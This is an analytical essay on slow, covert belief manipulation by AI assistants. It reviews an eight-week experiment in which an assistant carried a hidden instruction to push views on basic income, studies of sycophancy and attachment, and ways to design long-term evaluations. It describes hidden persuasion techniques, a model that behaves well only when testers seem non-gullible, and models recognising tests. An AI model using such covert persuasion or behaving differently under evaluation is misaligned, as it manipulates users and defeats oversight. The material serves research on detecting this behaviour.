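An assistant's users are also influenced by the news, their friends and events in their own lives, such as a rent increase. If these influences push in mixed directions, they roughly cancel out across many users, which makes the assistant's effect harder to measure but no smaller. If they consistently oppose the assistant, they reduce its net push. An opposing push of 0.003 SD a week would cut g to 0.002 and, at 10 per cent decay, lower the ceiling from 0.05 to 0.02 SD. News and conversation can also keep pulling people back to their original views, which amounts to faster decay.

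Competing information should therefore protect people best on widely debated subjects, such as a presidential election. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects there than they found for basic income, which politicians seldom discuss. The protection is weaker on obscure subjects, and it could fail if people also start relying on the assistant for news, because the system trying to persuade them would then select much of the information that might have countered its influence.

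A more damaging objection is that a hidden persuader gets few openings, because it has to wait until its subject can come up naturally and most conversations are about something else. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 5.75 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. In Velez and colleagues' own experiment, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about one conversation in thirty.

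Having fewer openings directly reduces g. If the assistant finds one opening a month instead of one a week, and each remark is as persuasive as before, the shift after two years falls from 0.52 to 0.12 SD without decay. With 10 per cent weekly decay, the shift stays around 0.01 SD, which is too small for anyone to notice or for most studies to measure.

A manipulator could respond by choosing a subject that comes up every day. An assistant that wanted to make people favour a retailer, or trust its own advice over a doctor's, would have many more chances to influence them than one promoting a tax policy. It could also push a general political outlook, which bears on far more conversations than any single policy. Velez and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that it would change answers on many topics, which would give auditors more evidence. The objection is therefore strong against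 slow manipulation on a narrow political question but much weaker against a broad slant.

### Premise 4: the user neither notices nor corrects it

People are poor judges of how much their own beliefs have changed. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, had people read a text that either agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. Afterwards, they reported their current beliefs and tried to recall their original ones. Their recollections leaned towards what they now believed. Someone who has come to support a basic income over two years might sincerely say that they had always liked the idea.

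People may also fail to notice the influence while it is happening. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarises two experiments from 2026 in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman of Cornell University says that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. The issues included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote, so the influence extended to questions on which some people already had a view.

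Users do notice some kinds of influence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects comments from people who had spotted sycophancy in chatbots. Many believed that companies had chosen it to keep users engaged, as social media platforms do. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, partly because of user feedback. Even the restrained assistant that Velez and colleagues built struck its users as slightly more biased than the ordinary one.

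These cases make it doubtful that slow manipulation would go completely unnoticed, but they are weak evidence of how often people miss it. Comments from users who spotted sycophancy don't show how many others missed it. The change to GPT-4o was also abrupt, so people could compare Friday's answers with the previous week's. If an assistant has behaved the same way since it was installed, its users have no earlier behavior to compare.

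Even users who notice a bias may not correct for it. A user who suspects that the assistant likes basic income can discount its next remark, but to undo the effect of earlier remarks, they would have to remember what they used to think. Wolfe and Williams found that people misremember their earlier views. Other users may notice the bias and keep using the assistant anyway. One commenter in the sycophancy study wrote that people begin to accept the manipulation "out of loneliness".

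The surest correction is to stop using the assistant. This ends the persuasion, and if the shift decays at 10 per cent a week, half of it will be gone in about seven weeks. Velez and colleagues found that users they had covertly persuaded were slightly less willing to keep using the platform, and they argue that the risk of losing customers should discourage companies from covert persuasion.

The risk of losing users deters a business that sells subscriptions, but a government or a wealthy owner might accept losing some users in exchange for influence over the rest. Leaving is also harder for people whose employer chose the assistant, or whose assistant holds years of useful notes about them. Users are less likely to leave because of influence that comes from training for engagement, since a developer that keeps only the versions people return to will tend to discard influence that drives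 users away and retain influence they do not mind. Researchers who study only the remaining users may miss the people who noticed and objected, because those people may have left.

### Premise 5: tests stop too early

Many persuasion experiments end almost as soon as the conversation does. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied manipulative conversations with 1,035 people. Its precautions included distractor questions to keep participants from simply echoing what they had just read, but it measured their beliefs only immediately after the conversation. The paper acknowledges that its results therefore cannot show whether people had really changed their minds or were complying for the moment.

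Studies of long-term use last longer, but still not long enough. The controlled experiments that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted three to 12 weeks, and most measured outcomes such as loneliness or attachment rather than opinions. In the illustration above, the cases with no decay and with 10 per cent decay are still almost indistinguishable after 12 weeks, at 0.060 and 0.036 SD.

The tests companies use to approve a release can be misleading as well as short. OpenAI's automated evaluations of the sycophantic GPT-4o looked good, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company released it because of the other results. A longer trial of the same kind might not have helped, because it would still have counted users' approval as a sign of success.

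Longer tests already exist, but the two discussed here don't fully answer this argument, because a test of accumulation needs both repeated exposure and a long follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after ten months, but only on a single conversation, while Velez and colleagues repeated the persuasion for just eight weeks.

Velez and colleagues reply instead that ordinary experiments overstate the danger by paying people to sit through a persuasive conversation. In their own experiment, one such conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. If that holds generally, short tests work as a cautious screen, since a model that cannot persuade people under these favourable conditions is unlikely to do so through passing remarks.

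This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but this screen measures what a model can do when someone tells it to persuade. Most leading models would score highly, including those that never try to persuade anyone in normal use. The result cannot distinguish an assistant with a hidden instruction from the same assistant without one. It is also little evidence of how large a stealthy effect might become, since stealthy remarks continue after a single open conversation would have ended.

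Even a two-year study would miss slow manipulation if the assistant behaved differently in the study than it does in people's homes. Developers usually test a model before release, but an operator may write a hidden instruction months later. The model that Williams and colleagues trained would have behaved well however long the test lasted, provided no tester seemed gullible. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

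## What experiments lasting weeks have found

The closest existing test of slow manipulation ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2026. Velez and colleagues gave people an assistant for everyday use and had it argue covertly against their views on universal basic income. The assistant changed their views about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did. Other trials have followed chatbot users for three or four weeks, but they measured outcomes such as loneliness and attachment, and the chatbots had no instructions to promote a position.

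### The eight-week experiment

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Their assistant resembled commercial ones, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode. People who already used another AI could bring a document describing their preferences, to make switching easier. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in the assistant rose over this period from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

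The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups. In the stealth group, 1,422 people used an assistant with the hidden instruction. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant throughout. The remaining 632 used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

The hidden instruction told the model to oppose whatever view of basic income the participant started with. The model had to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, then explain what a basic income was and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each remark sounded natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations,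 on any subject.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about money and work. They expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see at least one mention, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and a list of suggested economic topics to the assistant's home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen a mention. The average member held about 65 conversations, of which about two mentioned basic income. At that rate, a user would see roughly 30 mentions in two years.

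### The effect on opinions

The final survey asked three questions about basic income. The table compares the effects of the covert remarks and the open conversation, each measured against people who received neither.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude towards the assistant's side | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month for all adults | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
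| Increase in feeling that the assistant was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| Increase in feeling that it was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The evidence that the covert remarks had any effect is borderline. The researchers predicted the direction of the effect in advance and tested only for a shift in that direction, which gave a p-value of 0.025. A test for a shift in either direction would have given a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The estimate for the hypothetical vote is even less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

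None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. Their estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD and showed no clear rise.

The timing of the measurements favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old by then. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later to see how much of each effect remained, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Cancelling it was reasonable for a study of elections, but it was the more important measurement for understanding slow manipulation, because a small effect that lasts can eventually matter more than a large one that fades.

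The size of the shift also depended on its direction. People who had opposed a basic income moved 0.057 SD towards it, while people who had supported it moved only 0.022 SD away. The open conversation moved supporters further than opponents, so supporters were not harder to persuade. The difference arose because the assistant argued against the policy less often and less well. It mentioned basic income in an average of 1.8 conversations with each person it was meant to turn against the policy, compared with 3.0 with each person it was meant to win over, and it often began its criticisms by conceding the policy's benefits. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is tentative, but an operator who picked the easier direction might achieve a somewhat larger shift than the average.

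### Why the covert effect was so small

In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, open conversations with the two models that ran the assistant moved attitudes to basic income by 0.56 SD (DeepSeek V3.2) and 0.82 SD (Claude Sonnet 5), so weak models do not explain the result.

Rare exposure explains part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was about 0.068 SD (0.034 divided by 0.51), which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

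Fading may account for another part. In the 24 hours before they finished the final survey, about a quarter of participants had a conversation in which basic income could naturally have come up. Among those in this subgroup whom the message had reached, the estimated effect was 0.14 SD, twice as large as for everyone it had reached. With a seven-day window, the estimate fell to 0.087 SD. Membership in the subgroup depended on what participants chose to talk about, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. But the pattern is what one would expect if most of a passing remark's effect disappears within days, which would leave little to accumulate.

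The remaining difference, between 0.14 and 0.36 SD, is probably due to how little the assistant said about basic income in stealth conversations. Its sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation and 212 in an open one. The tenfold gap between the two methods is therefore roughly a factor of 2 for people the message never reached, multiplied by 2 for fading and 2.5 for the weaker message. On these figures, a manipulator who reached every user would only double the effect.

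Velez and colleagues also tested whether people changed their views more if their conversations gave the model more openings to raise basic income. To predict the number of openings, they replayed each participant's conversations from the first four weeks to a model with the hidden instruction and counted how often it raised the subject. The third of the stealth group with the most predicted openings later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views did not shift more.

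This is evidence against a rapid build-up, but the two thirds differed by only about one conversation. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, one more would add about 0.03 SD, and the margin of error is too wide to rule that out. The comparison therefore provides very little evidence about how hearing fifty such remarks would affect a person.

### A side test with more exposure

In the social media experiment, which ran during the first four weeks, the researchers avoided the problem of exposure by paying participants to raise the subject. For about a week, one version of the assistant argued that social media is good for mental health and steered web searches towards studies that supported this claim. The other version gave a balanced account. Neither disclosed its instructions.

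The effect fell from 0.168 SD to 0.101 SD in the first three weeks, a loss of about 16 per cent a week. It was between 0.06 and 0.08 SD in the surveys five to eight weeks after the first measurement, and at nine weeks it was 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero. These later figures roughly fit the same weekly rate of loss. They show no sign of a permanent effect, but they are too imprecise to rule out a small one.

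The belief that scientists consider social media harmful recovered more slowly than the rest. Eight weeks later, people who had used the favourable version were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to agree with it. This belief was about the state of the evidence, and the hidden instruction had told the assistant to feature the evidence on one side. The result is a hint that the effect of selective sourcing may outlast a change of opinion, but it concerns one of five questions in a test the researchers had not preregistered.

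### What users noticed

On a five-point scale, the stealth group rated the assistant about an eighth of a point higher for being biased and for trying to persuade them. The group was also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. An average difference this small could mean that most users noticed nothing and a few became suspicious.

The evidence that covert persuasion would drive customers away is weaker than the evidence on opinions. The researchers added these questions shortly before the final survey and treat the results as exploratory. After correction for the number of questions asked, the differences are only just statistically significant. The stealth group also trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But participants were paid to keep using the assistant, so their continued use is a poor test of whether customers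 would leave.

Users would probably like the assistant less if it argued harder. The researchers took 437 real messages that the assistant had answered with a covert remark, and had DeepSeek answer them again under the instruction for open persuasion. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the new answers 0.41 SD lower than the original replies.

### How far the result extends

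Some features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on basic income are unusually easy to change, and politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas. Conversations would also offer fewer openings for persuasion on other subjects. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3 per cent and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Even with the midterm elections approaching, only about 0.7 per cent concerned them. The payments and suggested topics probably created more openings than ordinary use would.

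Other features of the experiment limited how persuasive the assistant was. The researchers deliberately wrote a restrained instruction and relied on it alone, whereas a determined company could also train its model to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when the remarks began, and the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

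The most serious of these limits for judging influence over years is that participants had used the assistant only briefly. People who trusted the assistant before the remarks began moved 0.060 SD, and those who did not moved 0.021 SD. The difference could be chance, but its direction is consistent with trust making people easier to influence, and users may trust an assistant much more after three years than after a month.

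### Dependence and relationships

Three shorter trials examined how repeated chatbot use affects people's attachment to the chatbot and to each other. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, in which 2,028 British adults talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and "relationship-seeking". The warm versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experience and showed an interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations.

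In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the lead was 4 points. Attachment to the warm versions grew, however. Sadness when the conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the warm versions on average, and it increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Using the warm versions did not improve their emotional or social health.

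Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23 per cent of participants fitted that pattern, and they estimate that a warm model produced one additional case for every 23 people who used it instead of a cold one. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm model and lower with the warmest one, which pushed hardest for a relationship.

After four weeks in this trial, users of the warm versions agreed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points out of 100. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on this belief. Kirk and colleagues infer that the change requires repeated interaction.

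That result is the closest any of these trials comes to showing a belief that shifts only with repetition. But a single conversation might also have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it, because people in the single-conversation group answered a month after their conversation, while the others talked to the model until the end. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to the two groups. And nobody had instructed the model to argue that AI is conscious, so the change is better described as drift than as manipulation.

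*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels on these measures.

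But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so a bad month may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to the slight fall in loneliness across all participants. Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are more reliable. The differences were small, and some were surprising. After controlling for time spent, people who used a voice version were less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed, and people assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

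In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement instead of warmth in a three-week trial of 1,364 Americans. Most participants were randomly assigned a sycophantic model, a neutral one or one that challenged their views, and discussed a personal matter with it every other day. The rest used no AI. The models kept no memory of earlier conversations.

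People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic model were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70), though they did not spend less time with others. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a gradual accumulation. Only the feeling of being understood by the AI grew over the three weeks.

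These effects could matter for slow manipulation because friends and relatives are among the people most likely to contradict an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy's main long-term risk may be that it changes the relationships that would otherwise limit its influence. In their trial, people became more willing to consult the AI, which supports the first step of that argument. The trial did not test whether those people were then easier to persuade. The sycophantic and neutral groups had practically identical scores on a measure of intellectual humility, which includes openness to being wrong.

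In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier conversations made it seem slightly more like a friend but hardly affected attachment. *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day study of 992 people who asked a model for advice every day, found that personalised models changed people's attitudes and behaviour in seeking advice and sharing information. Both trials were too short to test the effect of years of stored conversations.

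All of these participants also knew that researchers were recording them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such participants may talk to a chatbot differently from people who use one on their own schedule, and that people who volunteer for a month of monitoring are not a random sample of users.

### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Velez and his co-authors measured the gap between laboratory and field within one group of people. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) uses public events to argue for a similar gap. Tadepalli accepts that AI models out-argue experts in experiments but finds no sign of this ability in politics. In Tadepalli's view, experiments test "easy-mode persuasion", in which people have volunteered their attention and trust the source by default.

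The essay's most useful evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters in the 2026 midterms. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it contacted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters contacted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations, so even a chatbot that persuaded everyone who stayed that long would have changed few votes.

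Tadepalli also looks at the election results. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the $187 million spent on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an AI-generated advertisement has little in common with a conversation. The essay's third example is OpenAI's first report on covert foreign operations that used ChatGPT, none of which reached a substantial audience. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, which may be no more typical than the Soviet ones that came to light.

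Simon makes the same case, focusing on the audience. He writes that being persuasive is the "easy" part, while getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving is useful for a campaign but not transformative.

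Getting attention is much easier for an assistant that someone already opens every day than for a campaign's chatbot, which has to interrupt a stranger. In the eight-week experiment, people in the stealth group averaged about eight conversations a week with the system that was trying to persuade them. Tadepalli allows for this difference by setting aside cases in which an AI controls a platform. But attention alone was not enough in the experiment, because the assistant still needed an opening in the conversation and then had only a sentence or two to use it. The sceptics are therefore right that laboratory effects shrink in ordinary use, though for a daily assistant this is mostly because openings are scarce and passing remarks are weakly persuasive.

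Another reply is that experiments understate what AI can do because researchers have to behave ethically. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, they ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly posted the model's arguments on the forum, they ranked at the 98th percentile. Those posts contained many lies, including one account's claim to be run by a trauma counsellor. The two tests scored persuasion differently, and people visit that forum to hear counterarguments, so the comparison does not show that lying caused the higher ranking. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects, and places current AI between a typical person and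 a typical professional at persuasion in the broad sense.

The sceptics face a stronger challenge from work that people delegate to AI, where the assistant does not have to wait for its subject to come up. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to expand or end a policy. At four points, and again for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, but the specialists did not know it had been given a preference.

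The specialists followed the agent's preference on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Those preferences alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations. More than half of the specialists considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

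This effect is far larger than any in the eight-week experiment, and it occurred among experts doing the kind of work they know best. But the trial measured something different. Going along with a reasonable suggestion during a task requires less than changing one's mind about a policy, and some of the specialists may have had no view to change. The trial also covered only one task, so it doesn't show whether an analyst who had followed the agent's preference for months would keep to it when working alone.

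## How to design an evaluation for effects that build up over months or years

A trial of slow manipulation needs enough participants to detect a small effect and has to run long enough for that effect to grow. Adding participants and adding time both cost money, and a short formula shows how far more of one can make up for less of the other.

### How many people a trial needs

A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it has a high chance of detecting. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for people who run randomised trials, uses the conventional threshold of an 80% chance.

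Suppose researchers give n people an assistant with a hidden instruction and another n people the same assistant without it, then measure everyone's opinion in standard deviations. Even if the instruction does nothing, the two averages will differ by chance, typically by about √(2/n), which is the standard error. Researchers normally call a result significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To get a significant result four times out of five, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), the multiplier that Jakiela gives in *Power Calculations*.

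Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the number needed. If r is the correlation between baseline and final answers, the baseline accounts for a share r² of the differences between people, and only the remaining 1 − r² can obscure the effect. Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, use the same term. For an effect of e standard deviations, the number of people per group is therefore

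n = 2(1 − r²)(2.8/e)²

Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of e = 0.034 after eight weeks of covert remarks. Detecting an effect of that size with no baseline measure takes about 13,600 people per group (2 × (2.8 / 0.034)²). With a baseline measure and r = 0.8, it takes 36 per cent as many, or about 4,900.

| Effect to detect (SD) | No baseline | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
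| 0.034 | 13,600 | 10,200 | 4,900 | 2,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 4,700 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 560 | 300 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 290 | 140 | 75 |

The correlation between survey waves, r, depends heavily on the questionnaire. In a study of door-to-door canvassing about abortion, Broockman and his co-authors found that r was about 0.5 for a single question and 0.9 for an index of several questions. By the formula, the required sample is a quarter smaller with the single question and four-fifths smaller with the index. Over two years r would probably be lower, since people also change their minds for unrelated reasons.

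The eight-week trial had a standard error of 0.018 SD, so its minimum detectable effect was about 0.05 SD (2.8 × 0.018), which is larger than the 0.034 SD it estimated. If 0.034 SD is the true effect, a trial of that precision would produce a significant result only about 60 per cent of the time, even with the one-sided test the researchers used. Better questions would not have helped much, because a standard error that small with 2,566 people already implies an r of nearly 0.9. To detect 0.034 SD reliably, the researchers would have needed slightly more than twice as many participants.

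In the formula, e is also the average effect over everyone in the group, including people the message never reaches. If the message reaches only half the group, the average effect halves and, as J-PAL points out, the required sample quadruples.

A longer study needs far fewer people to show whether a persuasive effect fades. If an AI system shifts people's views by 0.005 SD a week, the total shift after eight weeks is only 0.012 SD larger with no fading than with 10 per cent weekly fading. Detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 people per group, even with a correlation of 0.9 between baseline and final scores. After two years the difference is 0.47 SD, and fewer than 50 people per group would be enough, even if the correlation had dropped to 0.7.

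### Randomised panels

In a panel trial, researchers recruit people from a known list, record their views, randomly assign them to versions of the assistant, and survey the same people repeatedly for a year or more. This design gives the most direct evidence of whether effects build up, because it measures real people's beliefs and random assignment rules out most other explanations.

Broockman and colleagues estimate that a conventional canvassing experiment with two rounds of follow-up surveys costs over $1 million, excluding fixed costs. Four design changes reduce that to about $20,000: surveying people online, surveying them before the treatment, combining several questions into an index, and giving the control group a placebo. The $20,000 estimate assumes a standard error of 0.045 SD. Under otherwise the same assumptions, reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would cost about $275,000.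 Running an AI assistant for two years also costs far more than a canvasser's visit.

Placebos deserve more use in AI trials. In canvassing, the placebo is a visit about an unrelated subject, which shows researchers who in the control group opens the door. In an AI trial, researchers could instruct the control assistant to mention an unrelated subject, such as public libraries, whenever the other assistant would mention a basic income. They could then compare only the people who received a remark. If the remarks reach half the participants, comparing everyone in both groups takes four times as many people as it would with full exposure, but comparing only those who received a remark takes twice as many. This works if both instructions reach the same kinds of people, the placebo does not affect opinions on the main subject, and the same kinds of people drop out of each group.

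Surveying people more often also helps, up to a point. Blattman, in *The new must-read paper for field experimenters*, quotes an argument for measuring noisy outcomes several times after a treatment instead of once. But a person's answers in March and April resemble each other, so the April answer adds less information than an answer from a new person would. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2017), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, found that researchers who ignore this resemblance make their long panels too small.

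Recruitment and dropout are the main practical obstacles. Velez and his co-authors sent about 1,570 invitations for every person they randomised, and 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey. If a two-year panel kept 60 per cent of its participants, it would have to start with more than 16,000 people to finish with 4,900 in each of two groups. Recruiting them at the same rate would take about 26 million invitations, more than twice the 12.1 million usable email addresses in the voter files of the three states in that trial.

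Losing participants also reduces precision more than expected from the number lost, according to simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), because the remaining answers come from the same people and partly repeat one another. Dropout that depends on the outcome is worse because it can create an apparent effect even if nobody changes their mind. For example, an assistant that favours a basic income might irritate the policy's firmest opponents. If 4 per cent of its users leave, and their support was one standard deviation (SD) below average, average support among the rest rises by 0.04 SD, which is larger than the effect in the eight-week trial. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the assistant, and pay them the same as everyone else.

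Contamination occurs when the control group is also exposed to the influence. This hardly happened on the trial's platform, where the ordinary assistant argued the relevant side of the basic-income question with about 1 per cent of its users. Over two years, though, participants will use other assistants, and some may post a suspicious reply online where people in the control group can read it. If the influence reaches 90 per cent of the treatment group and 20 per cent of the control group, the required sample roughly doubles.

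### Holdout groups

A holdout is a random group of users who do not get a feature that everyone else gets. Facebook has run one since 2013, withholding advertisements from the news feeds of 0.5 per cent of its users. According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025), a fixed calculation on each new user's ID assigns them to a group effectively at random, and they stay in that group for as long as they use Facebook. New users keep joining both groups, so the experiment does not shrink as people leave. By 2022, according to Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media or do they*, millions of people had gone nearly a decade without an advertisement in their feed.

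Researchers offered Facebook users in 13 countries money to give up the site for a month, and analysed 53,083 responses. The median user wanted $31.95 to give it up among those who saw no advertisements and $31.04 among those who did, a difference that could easily be chance. The minimum detectable effect was $3.18, so even an experiment this large could have missed a difference of several per cent.

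An AI company could keep one group of users on a neutral version of its assistant and survey them every year alongside a similar group using the current version. The neutral version could be an older model or the current model without one suspect feature, such as memory or training on users' approval. Removing one feature gives a clean comparison, as Facebook's holdout did, but someone has to suspect the right feature. Using an older model might reveal an influence that nobody suspected, but that model would also be less capable, so after two years the groups could differ simply because one had a better assistant.

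The cost is modest for a large company, though running an old model means maintaining and securing it for years. Outsiders can do little of this without the company's help. If the company assigns people to groups when they sign up, it has no earlier record of their opinions, so r is zero and detecting 0.034 SD takes 13,600 answers per group. In the Facebook holdout, 3.1 per cent of those who saw the survey invitation completed the survey. At that rate, about 440,000 holdout users would have to see the invitation, and a 0.5 per cent holdout would include that many people only if the product had nearly 90 million users.

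Users in the other Facebook group responded at a lower rate, 2.4 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers to make them representative, and got similar results without the weights. But such a gap in response rates would be a serious problem for a study looking for a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation, because the people who respond may differ between the groups.

Contamination would also grow as the assistant influenced more people. If it changed opinion across a whole country, people in the holdout would hear the new opinions from friends and newspapers, and the comparison would understate the change. The Facebook study has a similar limit because it estimates the effect of removing advertisements for one user while everyone else still sees them.

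A holdout is easier to defend ethically than a panel with a hidden instruction, because the company does not manipulate anyone for the sake of the experiment. But people in a holdout usually do not know they are in one, and no ethics board reviewed the Facebook study. The company also has a conflict of interest, because if it had secretly told its assistant to favour a policy, it would have a strong reason to withhold the results.

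### Early indicators

Developers release new models every few months, so they cannot wait two years for each result. They could use an early indicator, a quick measurement that stands in for the late outcome. A short study costs little, few people drop out, and participants spend less time under a misleading influence. However, it is hard to find an early indicator that predicts the late outcome.

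A count of manipulative language is the most convenient measure to try, because software can produce it without a survey. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested this approach with 1,035 participants in Britain and the United States. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or beneficial to the user. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers ran detection methods from earlier studies on every conversation and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved.

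Only one score, an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, was related to the change in belief. Its correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. A detector may still identify manipulative language correctly, but a developer can't use its score to estimate how much people's beliefs will change.

Measuring belief directly after a few days or weeks is better, but it can overstate or understate the lasting effect. In the social media side test, the early figure was much higher than the lasting effect, while an influence that never fades can look negligible at week eight. Exposure is also a doubtful indicator, since participants in the eight-week trial whose conversations offered more openings did not change their views more.

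A more useful early indicator would be the share of an effect that survives for a month or two, because the rate of fading largely determines how much repeated small pushes can add up to. Researchers could influence people for a short period, then stop and track how much of the effect remains. Even this takes a large sample. In the side test, which had about 2,500 people in the later survey, the effect fell by 0.072 SD over the first three weeks, with a standard error of 0.038. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no fading to a loss of nearly half the effect each week. With a weekly push of 0.005 SD, the total shift would grow without limit if nothing faded, but would level off near 0.01 SD if nearly half faded each week.

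Evaluators also have to check the early indicator against late outcomes in at least a few trials that measure both, so they need long panels before they can safely rely on the indicator instead. A new model might persuade people differently, with effects that fade at a different rate, so developers would have to repeat the check from time to time.

### Simulated users

A language model simulating a user can complete two years of conversations in an afternoon. Simulated users cost little, do not drop out, and cannot be harmed. Mitchell and colleagues see simulation as a way to study harmful paths without exposing real people to them. Whether the results apply to people depends on how well models predict changes in human belief.

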